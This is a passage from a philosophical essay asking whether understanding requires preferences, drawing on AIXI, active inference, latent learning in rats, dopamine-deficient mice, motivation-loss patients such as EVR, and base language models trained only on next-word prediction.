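AIXI shows that the mathematics of learning doesn't require a learner to have preferences. But Hutter built AIXI from a theory of prediction and a theory of choice, so it is unsurprising that the two can be separated. Their separation also won't persuade anyone who thinks credences consist partly of preferences.

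According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), recent work shows that one could in principle move most of AIXI's difficult computation into the predictor. This makes it more plausible that a pure predictor could know nearly everything AIXI knows. It also means that such a predictor may need little added to become an agent.

### What incomputability costs the argument

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. The sum has infinitely many terms, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever print anything more. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but it can't tell how close it is.

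So the theory shows at most that knowing without wanting involves no contradiction. Solomonoff's predictor couldn't exist. It also avoids the problem that defeated Dennett's robots, since it examines every program and has no deadline. Any real approximation has to leave out nearly all the programs.

A fixed schedule could determine which programs to run, for example every program of up to 40 bits for one second each. This requires no preferences, but there are about a trillion strings of exactly 40 bits, and each extra bit doubles the number. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing resources to improve at a steady rate. A practical approximation therefore needs some guidance about which programs to try. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large neural network to predict internet-scale data is one way to approximate the ideal. Much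 of the selection would then happen during training, before anyone asks the network a question.

AIXI is also not part of the world it predicts. It considers only computable environments, and none of them can contain AIXI because it is not computable itself. A real forecaster is part of the world, and its forecasts may change what happens.

### Measuring intelligence by reward

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same mathematics to define intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). On their definition, an agent's intelligence is its expected total reward, summed over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

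Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

The total reward in each environment is at most 1. If an agent expects 0.8 in an environment with K = 2 and 0.4 in one with K = 3, those two environments add 0.8/4 + 0.4/8 = 0.25 to its Υ. AIXI maximizes Υ, so no agent can be more intelligent than AIXI by this definition.

Legg and Hutter explain their setting with a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 heads are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so a player who always guesses 1 wins half the time. We can add two players who guess at random, one who knows the odds equally well but doesn't care about money and one who doesn't know the odds. In the last column, the rules change so that every guess wins.

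| Player | Average winnings per round | Average if every guess wins |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the odds and wants money | $0.50 | $1 |
| Knows the odds and is indifferent | $0.33 | $1 |
| Doesn't know the odds | $0.33 | $1 |

Under the original rules, the indifferent player does no better than the ignorant one. When every guess wins, all three players do equally well. *Universal Intelligence* gives a similar example, a very complex environment where the reward is always at its maximum, so even doing nothing is optimal.

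Suppose we judge an indifferent mind by its own values, replacing the rewards with its utilities. Every outcome is worth the same to it, so its total utility in every environment is the same constant c, whatever it does. The definition gives Υ = c × Σ 2^(−K(μ)) for every policy, so an expert forecaster's policy scores the same as a rock's. A definition of intelligence as success at getting rewards can't measure a mind without goals, so a low score is no evidence that such a mind fails to understand.

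One could ask the players for probabilities instead of guesses and score them for accuracy. The indifferent player could then outscore the ignorant one. But this works only if the answers follow automatically from what the player believes. If answering is an action the player chooses, an indifferent player has no reason to report its beliefs rather than made-up numbers.

### Agents that want only information

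Laurent Orseau proposed replacing the reward with information. *AIXIjs* (2017) classifies the resulting knowledge-seeking agents as "utility agents", which have a utility function from the start and don't depend on an outside reward signal.

The two main versions are an entropy-seeking agent, which wants observations it can't predict, and an information-seeking agent, which wants observations that change its beliefs about how the world works. Suppose either agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The next toss has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the agent expects to learn 0.31 bits from it about which coin it has. Once the agent knows the coin is fair, the entropy of each toss rises to 1 bit, but there is nothing left to learn. The information-seeker would then have no reason to continue, though the entropy-seeker could keep tossing the coin forever.

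Reward-seeking agents must decide when to stop exploring and use what they know, while knowledge-seeking agents can simply explore, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

This second ability matters a great deal for understanding, because Solomonoff's limit applies only to errors about what the predictor observes. If nobody ever opens the right-hand door, a predictor can have a tiny total error and still have learned nothing about what is behind it. AIXI may also leave the door shut once it is confident enough that looking isn't worth the trouble. An information-seeker will open the door if it expects to learn enough.

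Knowledge-seeking agents still have preferences. They rank information above everything else, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes their motive as an intrinsic desire for surprise. They may also care a good deal about the outside world. For example, such an agent might prefer to keep the weather unpredictable, whereas a system that wanted accuracy might seed clouds to make the weather easier to predict.

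### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

AIXI starts with a predictor and adds goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead start with an agent that is good at achieving goals and ask whether it must have a model of its world.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action moves the agent from one state to another with some fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in, and can get from any state to any other. Someone gives the agent a goal rather than rewards, and the agent's policy chooses each action based on the goal and on what has happened so far. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs in order or find an engineer and report the fault.

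Two numbers describe the agent's ability. The goal depth n is the largest number of sub-goals in a row for which the researchers assume any competence. The failure rate δ sets a minimum for the agent's success, so its chance of achieving a goal is always at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

To recover the model, the researchers offer the agent a choice between two goals and see which one it pursues. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a sticky door succeed with some unknown probability. We tell it to try ten times, but first to commit to either more than 6 successes or at most 6. Then we repeat the test with 7 in place of 6. If a competent robot chooses more than 6 the first time and at most 7 the second, the door probably opens about 70 percent of the time. Repeating this kind of test for every state and action recovers all the probabilities in the environment.

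This resembles Elliott's method for telling the two monks apart, but Elliott gave no general proof. Richens and colleagues prove that their method works for their class of agents, although it recovers how the environment really works, which may differ from what the agent believes. If one assumes instead that the agent pursues its goals well *according to its own model*, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is wrong.

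For a transition whose true probability is P, the error in the recovered probability is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, this gives the following limits:

| Failure rate δ | n = 11 | n = 101 | n = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The recovered model is more accurate if the agent fails less often or can achieve longer sequences of goals. Long enough sequences make up for any failure rate below 1, so even an agent that usually fails at very long tasks must have a good model if its success rate stays at a fixed fraction of the best possible rate. But a small absolute error can be many times larger than the probability of a rare event, so a competent agent may never have learned about such events.

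The researchers also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate in the formula.

The result doesn't extend to agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for goals the agent must achieve with its next action reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action gives it the best chance, not how good that chance is. Similarly, the people with credences of 0.7 and 0.8 in rain both took the umbrella.

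### Why a model doesn't imply goals

Even if every agent that pursues goals competently has a world model, it doesn't follow that everything with a world model pursues goals. Similarly, people can know a city well without driving a taxi, even though every good taxi driver knows the city. Richens and colleagues themselves mention "passive oracles", which are essentially world models without an agent. They also point out that an agent could have learned a good model and still fail at its goals because it plans badly.

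We could learn little about an indifferent mind from their method, because it works by comparing an agent's choices with goals we know it is pursuing. As Levine notes, if we know only the behaviour, many pairs of a model and a goal will fit it. Richens and colleagues give the example of an agent that acts purely at random. Even if we can assign it beliefs and utilities that fit what it does, it doesn't need a world model to act at random, though it might still have an excellent one.

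It is also not clear that the agents in the theorem have an ultimate ranking. Their policies cover a huge range of goals, but someone else supplies the goal each time, so between tasks the agent resembles Robo with an empty "des" compartment.

The theorem supports the view that, in practice, understanding depends on preference. Richens and colleagues suggest that the need to achieve goals, perhaps without a second chance, could explain why animals evolved world models. If so, wanting things reliably leads to a model, but it may not be the only way to get one. In their experiment, the agents learned from records of random actions. Opening the right-hand door didn't require wanting anything, although random exploration would take much longer in a world with many more doors.

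### Preferences written as expectations

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, appears to remove the distinction between knowing and wanting. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense. When the prediction and the sensation don't match, the brain can revise the prediction or act to change the sensation. A goal is then a kind of prediction. For example, a person whose brain predicts a body temperature of 37°C puts on a coat when they sense that they are getting colder.

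Levine compares this picture with the usual one of an agent as a utility maximizer. Both agents have a model of how states of the world produce observations and how actions change those states. The utility maximizer updates its beliefs by exact Bayesian calculation, which is usually too expensive for a real mind, while the active predictor uses the best approximation it can represent. The utility maximizer then needs a utility function. The active predictor has a goal distribution g instead, which gives high probabilities to the observations it would like to receive. It picks the policy with the lowest expected free energy:

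expected free energy = expected surprise − expected information

The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x). The expected information is how much the agent expects to learn from its observations about the hidden state of the world.

Suppose the umbrella system has a goal distribution g that gives 0.99 to staying dry and 0.01 to getting wet. The surprise is then about 0.01 bits for staying dry and 6.64 bits for getting wet. If the system's credence in rain is 0.7, its expected surprise is about 0.01 bits with the umbrella and about 0.7 × 6.64 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 4.65 bits without it, so it takes the umbrella. The 0.7 comes from its model of the weather, and the 0.99 from g. Levine shows that setting the utility of each observation to log g turns the first term into ordinary expected utility, and that one can write any bounded utility function over observations this way.

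The second term can change which action an agent chooses, as Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Active Inference* with a T-shaped maze. Cheese is at one end of the crossbar, an electric shock is at the other, and a cue at the foot of the T shows which is which. An agent that goes left or right first is stuck with what it finds. The agent plans only one step ahead, so it can't foresee that the cue will help it find the cheese later. If cheese is worth 1, a shock −1 and the cue 0, a utility maximizer with the same horizon ranks all three moves equally. The active predictor goes to the cue, because the cue provides one bit of information, and then goes to the cheese. Levine describes the information term as a second kind of preference, for what the agent learns rather than what the world does.

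### The dark room

Critics argue that prediction alone can't explain why creatures do anything. If a mind's only aim were to avoid prediction errors, they say, it would find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because it could predict darkness and silence and always be right.

However, a creature that headed for the dark room would still have preferences. It would rank predictable places above all others, and might work hard to reach one. A mind with no preferences would have no reason to enter the room or leave it.

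The usual reply to the objection is that living things have expectations that a dark room doesn't satisfy. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum distinguish two versions of this reply in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*. In the older one, a creature predicts that it will be well fed and won't give up that prediction. As it gets hungry in the dark room, the prediction error grows, and the creature can reduce it only by going out to eat.

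This version does without desires, but the creature knows less about the world because it has to believe that its surroundings are better than they are and ignore evidence to the contrary. Colin Klein has pointed out a further difficulty. A thirsty creature must hold on to the prediction that it drinks water when thirsty, or it will stop predicting this and stay thirsty. But when it learns that the water is contaminated, it must give the prediction up. With separate beliefs and desires, it could learn about the contamination, stop wanting the water, and leave its other beliefs as they were.

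The newer reply uses expected free energy, which scores each policy by how much uncertainty it will remove and how close it will bring the agent to its preferred outcomes. Leading proponents still say that this replaces value with belief, because preferred outcomes are formally just a probability distribution over observations. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" is a technical term here for *any* probability distribution, and that something is a desire because of the role it plays.

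They support this by looking at how the standard models work. One table, A, stores which observations to expect in each state, another, B, stores how states change under each policy, and a third, C, stores the preferred outcomes. If an agent prefers to see red but finds only blue wherever it goes, it updates A and correctly comes to expect blue, while C still records a preference for red. The agent then expects an outcome it doesn't want, as Hume's merchant might.

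Junker and colleagues have the better argument on this point. If the preferred outcomes were beliefs in the ordinary sense, a lifetime of seeing blue would count as evidence against them. Wilson and colleagues, who include Friston, also hold that active inference keeps belief-like states separate from desire-like ones. The newer version still includes desire under another name, so it gives little support to the idea that knowing and valuing are a single process.

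### A flat table of preferences

Because preferences have their own table, we can make every entry in it the same. If g gives the umbrella system a probability of 0.5 for staying dry and 0.5 for getting wet, each outcome has a surprise of 1 bit, and the average surprise of any mixture of them is also 1 bit. The first term of the expected free energy then favours neither action, as was the case with equal utilities.

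The information term remains, however. Junker and colleagues note that an agent without preferred outcomes will choose whichever policy removes the most uncertainty. An active predictor made indifferent to outcomes therefore becomes a kind of information-seeker, which still has an ultimate ranking. In the maze, it would go to the cue even though it didn't care about cheese or shocks.

Wilson and colleagues propose that an agent should seek information only about the kinds of observation over which it has preferences. This change would remove this ranking too, because an agent with a flat table would have no reason to go to the cue or anywhere else. It could still learn from whatever it happened to see, since the rules for updating A and B don't use C. If left in the blue part of the world, it would come to expect blue, and it would find out whether there was any red only if something else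 moved it.

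## What happens to understanding when motivation fails in people and animals?

An active predictor that prefers no outcome over any other is hypothetical. Real animals always seem to want something, but experimenters can withhold their rewards, and a mutation or a stroke can remove much of an animal's or a person's drive. Psychologists and neurologists can then test what the animal or person still knows.

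### Rats in a maze without food

Early in the twentieth century, many psychologists thought that animals learn through reinforcement, in which a reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it. On that theory, rats that find no reward at the end of a maze shouldn't get better at running it. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested this in 1930. Their maze had 14 T-shaped units with dead ends. Curtains and swinging doors kept the rats from seeing ahead.

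Every rat was hungry. One group always found food at the end of the maze and another never did. A third group found nothing for ten days and then found food on the eleventh. UCF's *Psych in Real Life*, a teaching page from the University of Central Florida, gives approximate averages for the number of wrong turns:

| Trial | Always fed | Fed from trial 11 | Never fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
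| 11 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | 16 |

The late-fed rats found the food only at the end of trial 11, so trial 12 was the first on which it could affect their route. Their wrong turns fell from 16 to 5 after a single meal, whereas the always-fed rats had needed about six trials to get down to 16. Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, notes that the late-fed rats later surpassed the always-fed ones. Tolman thought the late-fed rats had been learning the layout all along and only now had a use for it. Psychologists call this latent learning. On day 10, nobody could have told from the rats' running how much they knew, just as the neighbour couldn't infer the umbrella system's credence when every outcome had the same utility.

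Several other early experiments found latent learning too, though some attempts failed, including one by Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale in 1949.

### Were the rats really unrewarded?

Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found that many overstate the result. One persistent error is the claim that these experiments prove learning doesn't require reinforcement. The unfed rats also improved, from 30 wrong turns to 16, so perhaps something was rewarding them.

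*Tell me why*, a paper on memory, suggests that one small reward was getting out of the maze at the end of the trial. In *Returning to home cage serves as an effective reward for maze learning*, Taniuchi, Ohgi and Nishikawa found that rats that could go directly from a maze into their home cage learned the maze about as well as hungry rats running for food. Rats that an experimenter lifted out by hand did significantly worse.

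Curiosity may also motivate learning. In Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues' *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), mice that were free to explore a labyrinth made about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour. After finding a reward only ten times, they could make a correct 10-bit choice, equivalent to picking the right option out of 1,024. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* describes mice that learned the shortest way to a shelter while exploring, before anything had threatened them. Even without a threat, animals that explore this actively seem motivated to explore.

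Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt ran an early experiment that helps separate these motives. They gave rats as much food and water as they wanted, then let them run a Y-shaped maze with food in one arm and water in the other. Later they made some rats hungry and others thirsty. The hungry rats tended to go to the food and the thirsty ones to the water, so they had learned where the food and water were when they wanted neither. They did have a reason to run, though, because each trial ended in a cage with other rats.

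Newer experiments reduce the role of exploration. In *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning*, mice that had only heard certain sounds, without feedback, later learned to sort them faster. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, ten days of running through a virtual corridor without rewards similarly sped up learning on a later task. Curiosity can't explain which sounds the first group heard, since the experimenters chose them, but it might still explain why the mice paid attention.

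A weaker form of the curiosity reply therefore still holds. An animal can learn about food without wanting food, and probably without looking for anything. But nobody has shown that an animal can learn without wanting anything at all, and it is hard to see how an experiment on healthy animals could show this.

### A map with an empty list of rewards

A computer model can go further, because its programmers can set every reward to zero. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, simulated Tolman's maze with an agent that stores two things separately. One is a table M, which records how often the agent can expect to visit each place s′ if it takes action a in place s, with later visits counting for less. The other is a list R of the rewards in each place. The value of an action combines them:

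Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, s′, a) × R(s′), over all places s′

Suppose that at some junction, to use invented numbers, M for the food box is 0.9 if the agent turns left and 0.2 if it turns right. While the box is empty, R is 0 everywhere, so both turns have a value of 0. The agent is indifferent about where to go, but M keeps improving as the agent moves around. If it then finds a reward of 5 in the box, the values become 4.5 and 1. The agent had to learn only one new number, the reward, because it had already learned M.

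In the simulation, agents that spent 50 trials in the maze without rewards reached the goal sooner, once the reward appeared, than agents that had to learn everything at once. The model shows that latent learning doesn't need a hidden reward, although it can't show that real rats had none. The program is also built to select an action at every step, even if the agent has no reason to move, while a rat with no motives might stay at the entrance.

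Where an animal goes also affects how much it learns. In an older experiment by Karn and Munn, some rats explored a maze until they reached the empty goal box, while others explored for a similar time and ended the session wherever they happened to be. Both groups later learned the rewarded task faster than rats that had never explored, but the rats that had kept reaching the goal box learned fastest. Menezes and colleagues reproduced this pattern with an agent whose table depends on its past behaviour, so exploring towards the future reward helps it more than random or misdirected exploration. An animal's wants normally guide its behaviour, so they also shape what it knows, even when it can learn without a reward.

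The table M also falls short of a full world model. It records where the agent's usual behaviour leads, so parts of it become wrong if a passage closes or the agent changes its habits. Tolman believed that rats had something better, a "cognitive map" from which they could work out new routes. His best-known evidence came from the sunburst maze of 1946. Rats learned a winding route to food, then had to choose among 18 other alleys when that route was blocked. They most often chose one that seemed to offer a shortcut to the food. But *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of attempts to repeat the experiment, reports poor replicability and little evidence that rats take shortcuts. During training, a lamp behind the food was the only light in the room, so Tolman's rats might simply have learned to run towards it.

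This affects what we can conclude from latent learning. Rats certainly learn which turns lead where without a food reward, but it is less certain that they form the kind of connected model that counts as understanding.

### Mice that cannot make dopamine

Geneticists have produced mice whose brains can't make dopamine, a chemical messenger closely involved in motivation. According to *Dopamine, behavior, and addiction*, these mice appear normal at birth, but they don't learn to look for food, and after weaning they starve unless someone force-feeds them. The paper cites this as primary evidence that learning from rewards requires dopamine.

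A mouse might also starve because it doesn't know where the food is. It might know, but get no pleasure from eating. Or it might know and enjoy eating, but feel no urge to get the food. Researchers describe these as failures of learning, liking and wanting.

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalls that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues believed that dopamine produced pleasure and that wanting and liking necessarily went together. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* explains that they began to change their minds after measuring animals' immediate reactions to tastes. Rats lick their lips at something sweet and gape at something bitter, much as human babies do. Rats with almost no dopamine stopped feeding themselves but still licked their lips when someone put sugar in their mouths.

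*Dopamine in the Brain* summarizes experiments in which Robinson and colleagues used a T-shaped maze with food in it to separate learning from wanting in mice that lacked dopamine. When the mice received L-dopa, a drug that restores dopamine, they did about as well as normal mice. This didn't show whether they had previously been unable to like rewards, learn about them, or seek them. So the researchers also gave some of the mice caffeine before training, which made them active without restoring dopamine. When these mice received L-dopa on a later day, their performance showed that they already knew where the food was, so they must have learned it without dopamine. The researchers concluded that mice can like rewards and learn about them without dopamine, but need it to seek them.

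This is close to a real version of Elliott's test for Robo, the see-through robot. The researchers changed the mouse's motivation without changing its knowledge, then inferred what it knew from its new behaviour.

However, *Updating dopamine reward signals*, a review, cites hundreds of studies in which disrupting dopamine made animals worse at learning. In one line of work, researchers altered mice so that their dopamine neurons were less able to fire in bursts. The mice then had trouble learning mazes, and the researchers could distinguish this from trouble performing what the mice had learned. The caffeine experiment therefore shows only that a mouse can learn one simple fact about a reward without dopamine.

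These mice also had preferences. According to pleasure-based theories of desire, a mouse that enjoys food has a preference for it even if it never looks for any. The lack of dopamine mainly took away the drive to act on that preference.

### Patients with empty minds

Mice can't tell us whether they are thinking, but some people with a comparable loss can. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients who did almost nothing unless someone prompted them. He called the condition loss of psychic self-activation. It is also called auto-activation deficit, psychic akinesia or athymhormia, the term the neurologist Michel Habib uses.

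According to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, these patients rarely move or speak spontaneously, lose interest in things that used to motivate them, and show little emotion. They describe their minds as empty. *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* adds that they tend to stay in the same place all day, and that any reactions to emotional situations are weak and brief. The usual cause is damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and often to the part called the pallidum.

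Outside stimulation temporarily reverses the condition, and this is its most informative symptom. A patient who has been sitting in silence, with nothing in mind by their own account, can respond when someone else prompts them. Some patients have no cognitive dysfunction apart from the behavioural disorder, so their knowledge and reasoning were intact throughout. Many others do have trouble with planning and mental control. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) reports a patient who had these problems and also confabulated, producing false memories without intending to deceive, after strokes in both halves of the thalamus and in the right putamen. The strokes could have caused each problem separately, so it would be a mistake to blame the patient's false beliefs on a lack of motivation.

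*Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* describes Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois's explanation of apathy. Normally, the basal ganglia amplify a signal that helps the frontal lobes select thoughts and actions. When damage weakens this signal, the person can still process the emotional side of a situation, but the prospect of a reward no longer triggers the behaviour that would obtain it.

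Liane Schmidt and colleagues tested something very like this in 2008 by asking patients to squeeze a hand grip. The patients squeezed harder when told to, but unlike healthy people, they made little extra effort when a harder squeeze would win them more money. Their skin still responded to the size of the prize, which suggests that the money had some emotional effect on them.

What these patients show about whether understanding needs preferences depends a lot on what a prompt does. It might briefly restore the patient's motivation. Perhaps the doctor's question makes the patient want to be helpful, so the patient is no longer indifferent when answering. Or the prompt might bypass motivation and start the right train of thought directly, as the caller's question does for a forecaster that never picks its own topics. Schmidt's result slightly favours the second reading, because an instruction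 worked where an incentive failed. But following an instruction may itself involve a motive, and squeezing is a much simpler task than explaining how an engine works.

On either reading, these patients are good evidence that having understanding is distinct from seeking it. They keep what they know but stop asking themselves questions. They also manage badly in that condition. Long-term studies have found no significant recovery of self-initiated action, and some patients got clearly worse.

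Some people who fail to start things still want to do them. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people with adynamia, a related lack of drive, who often talk about their plans and goals. They know what they want to do but can't get started.

### Akinetic mutism

Akinetic mutism is a more extreme loss and is harder to study. Patients hardly move, speak or change their expression, although their muscle tone and reflexes are normal. *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury* explains that doctors may mistake this for locked-in syndrome, in which a conscious person is almost completely paralyzed. But patients with akinetic mutism follow moving things with their eyes, and may swat a fly or pick up a ringing telephone.

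A ringing telephone seems to prompt a response, as the doctor's question does in auto-activation deficit, but answering it is much weaker evidence of understanding because it is an old habit that a person might carry out without thinking about who is calling. Standard tests don't help much either, because a patient who gives no answer gets the same score whether or not they know it.

Some patients recover enough to describe what it was like. In 1983, Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen reported the case of a woman who had stopped speaking after a stroke. She later told them that she hadn't talked because she had nothing to say, and that her mind had been empty and nothing had mattered. She seemed to have followed the doctors' conversations from early in her illness, but she hadn't felt any will to reply.

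If her memory was accurate, she understood speech while caring about almost nothing. She is perhaps the closest real person to the Zen monk, although her mind was far emptier than his. Her report, made after she recovered, is less reliable than a test. Following a conversation is also less demanding than working something out, because the speakers choose the topic and supply every step.

### Good answers and ruinous decisions

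Damage to a different area, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex at the bottom and middle of the frontal lobes, leaves people active and talkative but bad at running their lives. The most famous case is Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker who survived an iron rod passing through his head. Gage kept his memory and intelligence, but *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes how he seemed to stop caring about his commitments or other people's feelings.

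In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Damasio described a modern case, an accountant known as EVR, whose surgeons had removed a large tumour from this region. According to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, which retells the case, his intellect and memory were above average after the operation. But he went through two divorces in two years, drifted from job to job, and went bankrupt in a business venture with a disreputable partner. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more. *Economic and social values in the brain* reports that he would discuss each restaurant's seating plan and menu details.

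EVR clearly had enough information about restaurants, and he seemed to have enough social knowledge too. In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him hypothetical social problems, such as thinking of ways to reach a goal and predicting an action's consequences. He did at least as well as healthy people. Damasio later recalled that after listing plenty of good options, EVR said he still wouldn't know what to do.

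Later studies complicate this picture. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reviews how patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage judge moral dilemmas. They usually answer normally, but when saving several people requires seriously hurting someone with their own hands, they endorse the harm more often and more quickly than healthy people do. They also tend to judge attempted and accidental harms by the result and neglect the intention. Neglecting intentions looks more like a gap in their grasp of the situation than like understanding it and caring less, so some of what healthy people understand about each other may depend on emotional responses.

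All of these patients still had preferences. EVR married, divorced and invested. Gage's doctor recorded that he would have refused $1,000 for a few pebbles he had picked up from an old river bed, which is a strong but strange preference. These cases show that a good model of the world can coexist with preferences that work badly, but they are much weaker evidence about a mind with no preferences.

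### Bodily signals and four decks of cards

Damasio explained such cases with the somatic (bodily) marker hypothesis. When something turns out badly, the body reacts, for example with a racing heart or a sinking stomach, and the brain links that reaction to the kind of situation that caused it. When a similar option comes up later, the brain brings back the reaction or a trace of it. This marks the option as bad before the person has analysed it, so they can drop it and think about the rest. Like de Sousa, Damasio thought feelings narrow down what we consider. On Damasio's account, EVR could list restaurants but no longer had the signals that would have eliminated most of them.

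According to *Emotion-based learning*, researchers needed a laboratory measure of this kind of failure because observing people ruin their lives is unethical and imprecise. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced the Iowa Gambling Task in 1994. A player picks 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins some money, and some also carry a loss.

| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
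|---|---|---|
| Win on each card | $100 | $50 |
| Total wins over ten cards | $1,000 | $500 |
| Total losses over ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result over ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

Healthy players usually start with A and B and gradually move to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage keep returning to A and B. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* describes three explanations that researchers considered: the patients might be too sensitive to reward, insensitive to punishment, or insensitive to future consequences, good or bad. The researchers then built a version in which losses come immediately and wins come later, and the good decks have bigger losses but even bigger wins. Someone who was too sensitive to reward or insensitive to punishment should do well at this version. The patients still chose the bad decks, which suggested that they were insensitive to future consequences.

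In 1997 the same group measured how much players' palms sweated. Healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, and to avoid those decks, apparently before they could say what was wrong with the decks. The patients didn't show this anticipatory sweating. Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. If that is right, they had the knowledge but couldn't use it.

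The main criticism is that the healthy players may have consciously known which decks were better. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task with more detailed questions, and found that players who chose well could usually identify the better decks. So players' bodies may never react to the difference between the decks before the players are aware of it. The sweating could be a result of what the players know and play no part in guiding their choices.

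Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah raised another difficulty in 2005. In the original task, the bad decks seem excellent for the first few cards because the losses start later, so players learn to prefer those decks and then have to unlearn that preference. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the losses appeared early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. These patients may do badly on the standard task because they are slow to reverse a preference they have formed.

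There is even some evidence that the damage can make decisions less biased and more rational. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* reports this result from a comparison of 33 healthy people with a man who had damage on both sides of this region and 16 patients with damage on one side of the medial frontal lobe. This is evidence against the view that good decisions always need bodily signals, though a laboratory choice with clearly stated options is much easier than choosing a business partner.

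These criticisms weaken Damasio's explanation more than they weaken the original observation. EVR's test scores and bankruptcy are still facts, and none of the competing explanations implies that he had forgotten how restaurants or businesses work.

### Learning after the loss

Like the monk, every patient described here learned to speak, reason and recognize other people while they still had ordinary human wants. The neurological cases are therefore evidence mainly about whether understanding can outlast motivation, and they can't show whether understanding could have developed without it.

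A few results do concern new learning. EVR's memory was good after his operation, so he could presumably still learn facts, but he also still had plenty of motives. The woman with akinetic mutism apparently took in conversations while nothing mattered to her, but they were in a language she already knew. The dopamine-deficient mice are better evidence in one respect, because they had lacked dopamine from the start and still learned where the food was. But they were on caffeine when they learned it, they still enjoyed food, and what they learned was very simple.

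A child born with a complete auto-activation deficit would be a much more direct test. Such a child would depend on others for food, movement and anything to think about. It might learn a lot from being carried around and talked to, as the mice learned from sounds they hadn't chosen. But it would never reach for a cup to see whether it falls, or ask why it did, and those are among the main ways children learn how one thing depends on another.

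## Do language models know things without wanting anything?

A child who had never wanted anything, and who learned only from what other people showed it, would be a good test of whether understanding requires preferences. The nearest thing we have is a language model trained only to predict text, which never needed food or chose what to read. If such a model knows anything, it may have learned it without ever wanting anything.

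### Base models and assistants

Developers build a language model in stages. First they take a neural network and a huge amount of text, and train the network to give a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The result is called a base model. If x_1, x_2 and so on up to x_T are the words of a passage, and θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network, training lowers the average loss:

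L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Suppose the passage is "The street is wet because it rained". If the network gives "rained" a probability of 0.25, the loss on that word is 2 bits. If further training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 1 bit.

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete. Given a request for a cake recipe, it might continue with more requests. Developers turn it into an assistant like ChatGPT in later stages, called post-training, by teaching it to respond to instructions and give the kinds of answers people prefer. They often collect human judgements about which answers are better, train a separate reward model to predict those judgements, and adjust the language model to score well on the reward model. Because human preferences shape an assistant so directly, the base model is the better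 test case.

As with the network that forecast rain, low loss doesn't show that a base model wants low loss. Training can keep whatever makes the model's predictions accurate without making it want accuracy, much as selection kept Pietroski's kimu away from snorf. Low loss doesn't rule out that the model wants accuracy either, because a model that wanted to be accurate and one that wanted nothing could give identical probabilities and so have identical losses.

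### Word prediction and Atari

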